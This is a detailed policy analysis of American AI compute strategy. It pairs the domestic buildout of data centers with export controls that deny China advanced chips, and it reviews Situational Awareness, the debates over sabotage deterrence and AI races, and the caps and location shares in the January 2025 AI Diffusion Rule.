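# Building AI clusters at home while denying rivals advanced chips: the two halves of American compute strategy

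## What it means to pair cluster building with chip denial

American policy on artificial intelligence deals with computing power, or compute, in two ways. At home, companies are building very large AI data centers and the power supply for them, with the government's encouragement (the onshore buildout). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) forecast that America's biggest technology companies would spend some $670 billion in 2026 alone. Abroad, the government uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from rivals, above all China (chip denial). These controls have grown from a single rule in October 2022 into a body of law that reaches factories in South Korea and Taiwan. Since 2024, a number of plans and policies have treated the buildout and chip denial as parts of one strategy. Whether each makes the other more effective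 is a separate and harder question.

### Chips, clusters and the machines behind them

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images for games. The core of an AI model's work is multiplying vectors and matrices (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*), and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market with its H100, H200 and newer Blackwell series. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and China's best are Huawei's Ascend chips. Because chips differ widely in power, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. A cluster is many AI chips, usually at one site, linked so that they can work on one model.

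Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. Very few companies can make either part or package them together. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate memory production. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so a jump in demand raises prices long before it raises output.

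The factories depend in turn on chipmaking tools. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply machines for other steps, such as coating, etching and inspecting the wafers. Denial is possible only because this supply chain is so narrow, but several of the best places to apply it are in allied countries, outside direct American control.

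AI companies need chips to train models, run them for customers and do research. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The largest American training runs had reached about 100,000 when he wrote, at xAI's site in Memphis, and the paper cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Every answer a model gives a customer also takes computation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research. It also argues that the advantage of having more chips compounds, since more chips lead to better products, which bring in money for more research.

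Gains in efficiency could weaken this strategy. *Global Compute and National Security* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. So far, companies have used the savings to build larger models and serve more users. A later CNAS report found that renting an H100 cost more in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though ageing hardware usually gets cheaper.

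### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022. It required a license to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which the chip exchanges data with others. The rule also covered tools for advanced chipmaking. Nvidia kept selling to China by introducing the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips with slower connections. On October 17, 2023, BIS closed that gap by basing the limits on total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) and performance per unit of chip area, so slower connections no longer helped. The update of December 2, 2024 added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools.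 According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it also extended American jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology and added 140 Chinese organizations to the Entity List, a register of buyers for whom exporters need a license. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended chip licensing to most of the world.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the export controls as a deliberate sequence, moving from chips to the tools that make them and then to the components of those tools. None of these steps concerns American data centers. The controls are a separate policy from building clusters at home, and connecting the two requires an argument.

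### The pairing as its analysts state it

Harithas writes in the CSIS paper that export controls are "just one half of a paired strategy." They restrict China's supply of compute, while American industrial policy and partnerships abroad extend the American lead. He describes the purpose as setting China back and getting the United States first to artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The 2025 CNAS report describes a version with a larger role for other countries, in which the United States keeps the most capable infrastructure under its own control and supplies partners with compute somewhat below the frontier. Esposito and Sergi (2026) describe an older pairing, of export controls with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It is easily confused with the newer one, but the act subsidizes chip factories rather than AI clusters.

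Some analysts would keep building clusters without also denying chips to rivals. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute argues that denying individual chips matters less strategically than it once did, and that data centers, power and speed of deployment will drive the next phase of competition.

### What the arithmetic shows

Suppose American companies hold 10 units of compute and Chinese companies hold 1. These numbers are illustrative but close to published estimates. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, in AI Frontiers, estimates a ratio of roughly 10 to 1, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates 9 to 1. The American lead is usually measured as this ratio, American compute divided by Chinese compute, but it could equally be measured as the difference between the two.

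| | American compute | Chinese compute | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 9 |
| Double American compute | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 | 19 |
| Halve Chinese compute | 10 | 0.5 | 20 to 1 | 9.5 |
| Do both | 20 | 0.5 | 40 to 1 | 19.5 |

Building clusters and denying chips each double the American lead when it is measured as the ratio of American to rival compute, so together they quadruple it. When the lead is measured as a difference, building adds 10 units and denial adds half a unit, for a total of 10.5.

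Much of the argument therefore depends on whether compute is compared by ratio or by difference. Taking half a unit away from China changes the ratio as much as building ten units in America, but changes the difference only a twentieth as much, so denial looks far more attractive by the ratio. The ratio seems the better measure where the two sides' systems compete directly, as when AI agents defend networks that other AI agents attack. It is a poor measure of what a country can do for itself, since the number of American patients or customers that American compute can serve does not depend on how much China has. Even in research, the ratio overstates the leader's advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot perfectly parallelize their work.

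The two halves of the strategy reinforce each other if denial helps Americans build more compute, or if building makes denial more effective. The jump to 40 to 1 is not evidence of either, because doubling American compute doubles the ratio whether China has 1 unit or half a unit, and takes the same chips, power and years in both cases. An effect of one half on the other would move the ratio away from 40 to 1. If denial freed enough chips to lift the American total from 20 units to 22, the ratio would rise to 44 to 1. If denial hurt American chip companies so badly that the total reached only 18, it would fall to 36 to 1.

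Harithas himself has doubts about national totals as a measure. In the CSIS paper, he focuses on whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. On this view, only China's largest single cluster matters, so the country could be far behind in total and still have enough chips in one place. A hundred thousand chips, the scale of the Memphis site, would be about 2 percent of the 4.6 million he expected China to hold by the end of 2025, though many of those were weaker models. The Council on Foreign Relations applies similar reasoning to exports, warning that three million H200s would let China build some of the largest AI data centers in the world.

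If frontier training requires a cluster of some minimum size, the two policies can succeed together where each would fail alone. Suppose a frontier training run needs a cluster of 0.3 units, and China has 1 unit of compute, all of which it can pool. If chip denial halves China's compute to 0.5 units, it can still train a frontier model. If instead Americans double the size of their clusters, so that keeping up takes 0.6 units, China can still keep up with its full unit. It falls short only if both happen, because it then has 0.5 units and needs 0.6. This is the best case for the pairing that arithmetic alone can make, and it is close to what Harithas expects in the long run, when the minimum needed to compete runs to millions of chips. But it assumes that the minimum rises as Americans build larger clusters, and that a single site is the right thing to count. Harithas notes reports that China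 already trains models across several data centers. If that works well, the size of the largest cluster matters much less.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) rejects the premise of all these yardsticks, that countries are racing to a finish line. It argues that what matters is how well a country puts AI to work across its economy. If that is right, no single cluster is decisive, although wide use of AI also takes a lot of compute.

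### Five ways one half can act on the other

Five causal links connect cluster building and chip denial. They do not all point in the same direction, and some strengthen or weaken with market conditions.

Scarce chips are the most direct link between the two policies. When TSMC and the memory makers are already producing all they can, a chip not sold to China can go to an American company. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concludes that Chinese orders take chips from Americans if they compete for a shared input, if that input is scarce, and if the manufacturer would otherwise have used it for American customers. The evidence for all three was strong for new H200s but weak for those already in Nvidia's stock, because few customers were still buying that model. In March 2026, for example, with sales to China stalled,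 Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, for which it had American orders. The link is recent, though. A company gains little from extra chips if it lacks the power to run them, and according to CNAS, power for data centers was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before chips took its place in 2026.

Building clusters at home also helps the United States deny chips to rivals. Chips abroad are open to diversion, the movement of a controlled chip from its approved buyer to someone who is not allowed to have it, and to remote access, in which a customer rents them over a network and never imports anything. The researcher Lennart Heim said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that nobody needs an AI chip in their basement to use it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that one aim of the January 2025 rule was to keep the largest clusters in the United States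 and a few close allies. Chips in a guarded data center in Texas would certainly be harder to smuggle, but a thief could still copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the other side of the world. Parrack warns that such a theft could erase much or all of the American lead overnight, and thinks the leading labs are not on course to withstand attacks by a state.

Denial also costs American companies sales. In 2025 the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit the earlier rules, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued that such losses weaken American competitiveness and speed up China's own chip industry. If lower revenue means less research, American clusters end up with worse chips. How much this matters also depends on the chip shortage. A company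 with more orders than it can fill loses little when one customer drops out, so the shortage strengthens the case for denial in a second way, and a glut would undercut both. The $5.5 billion is not much of a guide to the long-run cost, since it came from a sudden ban on a product made for one market.

China can also retaliate, and the onshore buildout needs things that China sells. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a rush for energy and critical inputs, with China quietly taking up positions in the lower layers of the industry. The clearest episode so far involved rare earth magnets. In May 2025, BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. This is good evidence that retaliation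 can loosen export controls, but weaker evidence for the link at issue here, that retaliation raises the cost of American data centers.

The last link between building and denial is allied buyers, the countries and companies outside the United States that buy American AI chips and are not targets of denial. Their orders help pay for the next generation of chips, and their territory holds part of America's own computing capacity. CNAS says most chip exports involve American firms building data centers abroad. Controls that reach these buyers may therefore slow the American companies they are meant to help. They may also change how the buyers see their supplier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent being placed below the top group in the January 2025 rule, and that countries which had accepted American controls on China might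 reconsider once those controls applied to them too. The United States also needs some of these governments as partners in denial. It had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools with its own.

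## The 2024 plan for American clusters in Situational Awareness

On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive around 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, by the end of the decade. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this timetable rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The essays are still the fullest early private case for building the largest clusters in the United States while keeping China from matching them. Aschenbrenner calculates the power, gas wells and money the clusters would need, but gives chip export controls only a few sentences.

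### A trillion-dollar cluster by 2030

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from the growth in compute used to train the largest models, which had been about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Aschenbrenner extended this trend from the 2022 cluster that trained GPT-4 out to 2030, assuming one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
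|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20 percent of US electricity |

He acknowledges that these figures are rough estimates. He thought AGI would probably need only the $100 billion cluster, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected.

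The largest training clusters account for only part of the spending, because companies also need chips to serve customers. Aschenbrenner put total world investment in AI at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030. The 2026 figure now looks low, if anything, beside the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues forecast for the biggest American technology companies alone. The two figures measure different things, and both are forecasts. But even if a quarter of the $670 billion went on things other than AI, these companies alone would reach his figure for the whole world.

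The plan's power supply was harder to believe, because American electricity generation had grown barely 5 percent in a decade. Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate just under 150 GW with simple generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also make electricity from their waste heat. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. A rig drills about three wells a month, so the 40 rigs then working in the Marcellus could drill them in ten months. Gas plants cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW.

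His count of 1,200 wells is somewhat low by his own figures. He assumes that a new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would supply 12 billion. That is enough for about 83 GW from combined-cycle plants but only 50 GW from simple generators, and 100 GW would take roughly 1,400 to 2,400 wells. He also says that two new wells a month would make up for depletion. But a well that produces 20 billion cubic feet over its life covers less than two days of the cluster's demand, so the cluster would need closer to 20 new wells a month. Seven rigs could still drill that many, and his main point that the country has enough gas still holds.

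Aschenbrenner admitted that building enough gas turbines would be harder than drilling, though he thought it doable. Less than a year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, found that gas turbines were sold out across the market. Harris and Harris wrote that new gas plants of several hundred megawatts took five to seven years, but could take just over two if the government removed permitting and supply delays. Aschenbrenner also blamed regulation more than physical limits. He wanted exemptions from environmental review and faster approval of transmission lines, and he was willing to set climate commitments aside.

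Aschenbrenner expected power to limit the buildout more than chips would. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were already bottlenecks in 2024, but he thought both would be comparatively easy to expand. According to CNAS, power was the tighter limit in 2024 and 2025, but not in 2026. His expectation may explain why he never claims that denying rivals chips would leave more for Americans, since companies short of power could not have used them.

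### Why he puts data centers ahead of factories

Aschenbrenner was content to have chip factories abroad as long as the data centers were in America. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear warheads there. The data center's location matters more because it holds the finished model and can run it, while chips are only an input. Chip factories had also proved slow and expensive to build in America, and he thought Japan and South Korea were better places for new ones.

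The comparison is weaker for the factories than for the data centers, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, while uranium comes from many countries. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this dependence in a later chapter, where he asks readers to imagine most of the world's uranium lying under Berlin in 1960. He also notes that forecasts for AGI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan both centered on 2027. Harris and Harris add that bringing chip fabrication home would not be enough. They estimate that TSMC's Arizona plant could make about 11.5 million H100-equivalents a year if it made nothing else. TSMC could package about 11 million a year in total, almost all of them in Taiwan.

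*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accordingly gives chip factories a much higher priority and makes domestic chip manufacturing a main part of its plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that an AI race would itself make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war. A war there would cut American data centers off from new chips even if no one attacked the data centers themselves.

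Aschenbrenner objects most strongly to clusters in the Gulf, where rulers were offering cheap power and money. A host with physical access to the machines could steal a model's weights more easily, and might pass them to China. It could also seize the data center once the race grew tense, and build AGI itself. Even the threat of doing either would give it leverage, much as oil did in the 1970s. He would accept clusters in close democratic allies. Washington nonetheless backed large data centers in the Gulf in May 2025.

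Of the three dangers, seizure supports the rule best, because only location can prevent it. Theft is a danger at every site, and Aschenbrenner complains elsewhere that laboratories in San Francisco were already leaking. A host government's leverage depends on its share of the total, so a government hosting one of fifty American clusters could threaten very little.

### How much of the denial half he argues for

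*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on competition with China, gives an assessment of Chinese chipmaking that is in tension with chip denial. China could already make chips at 7 nanometers, the generation of Nvidia's A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B seemed only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. Nobody knew how many chips China could produce, but Aschenbrenner thought there was a good chance of large-scale production within a few years.

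He also argued that higher production costs would matter less than they seem to. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia GPU, and GPUs account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. If China's manufacturing costs were three times as high, a Chinese data center would therefore cost at most about a quarter more. China was also far better placed on power, the constraint he considered decisive, because in ten years it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He thought it quite plausible that China would outbuild America on the largest clusters.

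If so, export controls cannot secure the lead. Aschenbrenner looks instead to protecting algorithmic secrets, the techniques that let a laboratory get more out of the same compute, which are the main subject of *Lock Down the Labs*. He estimates that stealing them would help a rival as much as having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Export controls, by comparison, make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories.

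He does not convert these figures into time, but his trend lines allow it. Compute and algorithms each improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they improve roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a threefold handicap in compute sets China back about six months, while a tenfold to hundredfold advantage in algorithms equals one to two years of progress. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on his guesses about the value of secrets that outsiders cannot inspect. They explain his priorities, because he also wants a lead of one to two years.

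He wants a lead that large for safety as well as for power. With a lead of one or two months, he expects both countries to rush through the period in which AI automates AI research, with no time to check whether they can control the results. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could spend six months on safety research and still be ahead. He considers the military stakes equally large. He compares a lead of one to three years to the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, and thinks it could be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

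*Situational Awareness* argues at length for keeping secrets and model weights from spies and keeping clusters out of unreliable hands. It mostly takes for granted that rivals should be denied advanced chips. It calls the existing chip controls prescient and a huge deal, and asks in a footnote why Western high-bandwidth memory was still exempt, a gap that BIS closed six months later. *The Project*, the chapter on a future government effort, adds that an alliance including Japan and South Korea could control the whole chip supply chain. These chapters propose no new limits on chip sales and no measures against smuggling, and they do not estimate how much compute China would have without the controls.

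*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* takes chipmaking and the $100 billion cluster as Aschenbrenner's candidate for the hard step that America can stop China from copying, and cites the export controls as a sign that the government agrees. This reading fits American policy better than it fits Aschenbrenner, who doubts that the step would stop China for long. He took the export controls for granted, but they have proved less stable than the buildout at home. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that his forecasts for computing and energy held up better than those for politics, and lists looser export controls among the developments he didn't expect.

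### Sabotage and the matching race

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expects that a country falling behind will have a big incentive to disable its rival's clusters before the rival pulls irreversibly ahead. *The Project* gives the government the task of protecting data centers against sabotage and attack. Other writers think the danger is serious enough to justify changing the plan.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their central idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly degrade a training run, mount a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data center. A rival has reason to act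 whether it expects the project to succeed or to run out of control, since either outcome threatens its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that governments should keep it stable by communicating clearly what would trigger an attack, allowing some transparency into data centers and building them far from cities.

Superintelligence Strategy warns most strongly against a crash program, which it pictures as a government compound in the desert filled with chips that officials have redirected from private companies. According to the paper, satellites could easily find the compound, and China would act before it was finished.

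They keep chip controls. They reject selling chips to anyone who can pay, adversaries included, and want governments to know where high-end chips are. But the controls are now aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states, while the threat of sabotage restrains the great powers. These controls need good tracking of chips, but they do not require the United States to get as far ahead of China as it can.

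It is hard to know whether rivals would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The precedents show that governments think about prevention but can also decide to live with a rival's new weapon. The theory is also disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a reply by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in April 2025 that MAIM would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

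*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence fails on its own assumptions. It grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. China and Russia would then have to regard an American project as a threat to their existence. They could keep pace by stealing its results, in which case America would gain nothing, but if security were too good for theft, their only remaining option would be force. Aschenbrenner's main recommendation, to lock down the laboratories, would therefore replace the risk of theft with the risk of attack.

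Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something that draws gigawatts. Or the rivals might prefer to keep racing because they think they have a good enough chance of winning, which requires a close race where no one has a comfortable lead.

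Chip denial bears on the third way out. Effective controls make China less hopeful of winning, which removes a reason for restraint. They also make it harder for China to catch up by building, which makes theft and sabotage relatively more attractive. Meanwhile, the onshore buildout concentrates the most valuable targets in a few visible places. On these assumptions, each half of the strategy makes the other more dangerous, an effect that a simple compute ratio does not capture.

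They conclude that both sides would be better off holding back, and they model the choice as a trust dilemma. Each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps these last two payoffs, but its text makes the intended order clear.) Each side does best by matching the other, and with these payoffs a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other side will too. Even far from perfect inspection could therefore be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

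The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If it were 12, winning alone would beat mutual restraint, and racing would be the best choice whatever the other side did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they expect a lone winner to face war, loss of control over its own system, or the end of its democracy. Someone who thinks the United States could avoid all three will choose a higher number and reach the opposite conclusion. The two camps disagree about how much winning alone is worth, and the game cannot settle that.

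The Gladstone report accepts most of the prediction and recommends going ahead anyway. Harris and Harris spoke to more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and intelligence officers, and toured a data center with some of them. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris conclude that such a strike could put a $2 billion site out of action for that long. The details are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the claim. They also found that many transformers and other components come from China, which could delay deliveries without announcing a policy. Their sources did not think anyone could hide a superintelligence cluster, and they expect China to speed up its own projects and disrupt the American one as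 soon as it learns of it.

Their plan combines new, secure American data centers with a much broader effort to deny China advanced chips. They would replace lists of forbidden buyers with lists of approved ones, and ban whole classes of chips and tools instead of setting narrow technical limits, because China has repeatedly built useful clusters from mixed and older hardware. They put delaying China ahead of both securing American laboratories and making progress at home, because they doubt that faster American development would produce a large enough lead. Security agencies would do part of the delaying, including through offensive operations. This goes well beyond Aschenbrenner and makes sabotage part of the American plan as well as a threat to it.

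Harris and Harris respond to the charge that this invites escalation by arguing that the danger already exists. Private companies say openly that they are building superintelligence, and a rival who believes them has reason to steal or sabotage their work whether or not the government joins in. They also say China is already pushing so hard that it could hardly do more. The first point is good, and it applies equally to any objection that treats a government project as the only provocation. The second is hard to reconcile with their warning elsewhere in the report that a national project would cause China to accelerate. Their main evidence for a Chinese effort on this scale is a one-trillion-yuan AI investment plan, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate project in January 2025. The timing is consistent with a race in which each country matches the other's investments, but large investment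 plans take more than a few days to prepare.

Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative to a lead is worse. He thinks a treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was different, he argues, because each side kept thousands of weapons and cheating gained little. He would negotiate once it was clear that the United States would win, offering China a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous uses. Harris and Harris are no more hopeful about an early agreement. None of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and the chips that could verify an agreement were years away.

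The weak point in Aschenbrenner's sequence is its timing. America would offer China a deal once everyone can see that America will win, which is when Katzke and Futerman expect an attack. Aschenbrenner knows this, and proposes the deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But he also says the winner could soon disarm the loser, so China would have to rely on an American promise that no one could enforce. An offer made while China could still threaten to catch up would be more credible, but it would give up some of the lead that his safety argument depends on.

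Futerman had already raised a different objection in July 2024. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the essays help make their own prediction come true, because presenting AI as a contest for national survival makes that contest more likely. Aschenbrenner insists that his account of a coming government project is mainly a description. Describing such a project and encouraging it are hard to separate in a work read so widely in Washington and Silicon Valley, but the 2022 export controls and the companies' plans for gigawatt sites came before it.

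Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese laboratories, makes a more modest case for a lead that avoids some of these difficulties. It argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute, thanks to their own innovation and to export controls, and mainly need to avoid squandering it. This would require neither a desert compound nor a crash program. Katzke and Futerman leave room for such a policy, since they object to a race to superintelligence but not to a general technological advantage. The sabotage objection is therefore much stronger against a crash program than against commercial data centers combined with chip controls.

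That distinction protects American clusters only to the extent that Beijing can make it too. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centers, although they concede that training spread over many sites would be harder to spot. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be trained and run on the clusters that companies were already planning for their products. If he is right, a foreign observer has little way of telling whether a gigawatt site in Texas is part of a superintelligence project.

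## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, on how advanced AI chips and models could spread around the world. Aschenbrenner had wanted the largest clusters in America or in close democratic allies, but private companies choose the sites, and he had not worked out how a government would steer them. The rule used percentages, allowing an American company to get a general permit to ship chips to data centers in most of the world if it kept at least half of its own AI compute in the United States. It is the only official text that combines chip denial and the onshore buildout in a single formula.

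No company had to meet those percentages. Most of the rule's obligations were due to start on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the rule days before. A CustomsMobile copy of the regulations still contained the percentages in August 2026. The rule can be judged only by its text, the reactions to it, and where companies already had their data centers.

### Three groups of countries

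BIS now required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers it considered safe. Earlier controls had required licenses only for listed destinations. BIS justified the worldwide requirement by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

Eighteen allies made up the top group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked for use within the group, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent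 outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counts 23 such countries, plus Macau. The remaining countries formed the middle group, which put Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore in the same category as Yemen.

BIS considered where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered as well as where the data center was located, so it treated a Chinese company's data center in Germany the same as one in China.

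### The caps for the middle group

BIS set its limits in points of total processing performance, the measure it had used for individual chips since 2023. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and multiplying that figure by the bit length, 8, gives roughly 15,830 points. The national cap of 790 million points therefore comes to about 50,000 H100s (CSIS calculates 49,901). The cap was a single total for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them.

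| Limit | Points | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

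Small orders needed no license and did not count against the national cap. The exception was meant for buyers with no plans to train frontier models, and they had to order directly rather than through a distributor. It relied heavily on buyers' own certifications that they had stayed under the yearly limit, which a smuggler with several shell companies could easily sign. Thirty buyers at that limit would together receive slightly more chips in one year than their country's cap allowed in three.

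BIS set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, and real training might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a single cluster of 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about two months, while 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years. The small-order limit therefore kept buyers far from the frontier, but a country that pooled its entire cap could have trained a model at the 2025 threshold. BIS intended the caps to permit any model short of the frontier, but they would keep countries behind it only if frontier models kept requiring more compute.

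The cap would have allowed the same computing power with each generation of chips, but fewer chips. CSIS, which warns that the cap would shrink, puts it at 50,000 H100s, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s. Later chips would probably deliver the same computing power for less money. The growth of American clusters would have made the cap tighter.

### Permits for data center operators, and the location shares

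Large operators could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for one of two Validated End User authorizations. Chips shipped under either authorization did not count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

The national permit covered one company in one country and carried the rising quotas shown in the table. Several companies in the same country could each hold one. BIS set the quotas to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The universal permit was open to companies based in the United States or a country in the top group, and covered data centers everywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau. It limited where a company's chips could be, but not their total number.

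For both permits, the Bureau of Industry and Security required operators to stop depending on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment, pass an outside security audit every year, and report twice a year how many chips they had at each site. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Seizure was one of Aschenbrenner's main fears about the Gulf, but a company's procedures would not hold off a host government for long.

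The location shares applied only to holders of the universal permit. They could place at most 25 percent of their AI compute in the middle group as a whole and at most 7 percent in any one middle-group country. If they were American, they could also place at most 50 percent outside the United States. BIS counted the chips that a company owned together with its parents and subsidiaries, weighted by performance. Here are the limits for two American operators, one with a million H100-equivalents and one with a fifth as many:

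| Location | Share of the operator's compute | Operator with 1,000,000 | Operator with 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 | at least 100,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | at least 75% | at least 750,000 | at least 150,000 |
| All middle-group countries | at most 25% | at most 250,000 | at most 50,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | at most 7% | at most 70,000 | at most 14,000 |

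The larger operator could place up to 70,000 chips in a single middle-group country, more than that country's entire national cap, so it would have to spread its 250,000 middle-group chips over at least four countries. If it used that allowance in full, it could place no more than another 250,000 in allied countries. The smaller operator could place only 14,000 chips in any one of the middle-group countries, so the percentage limits favored companies that were already large.

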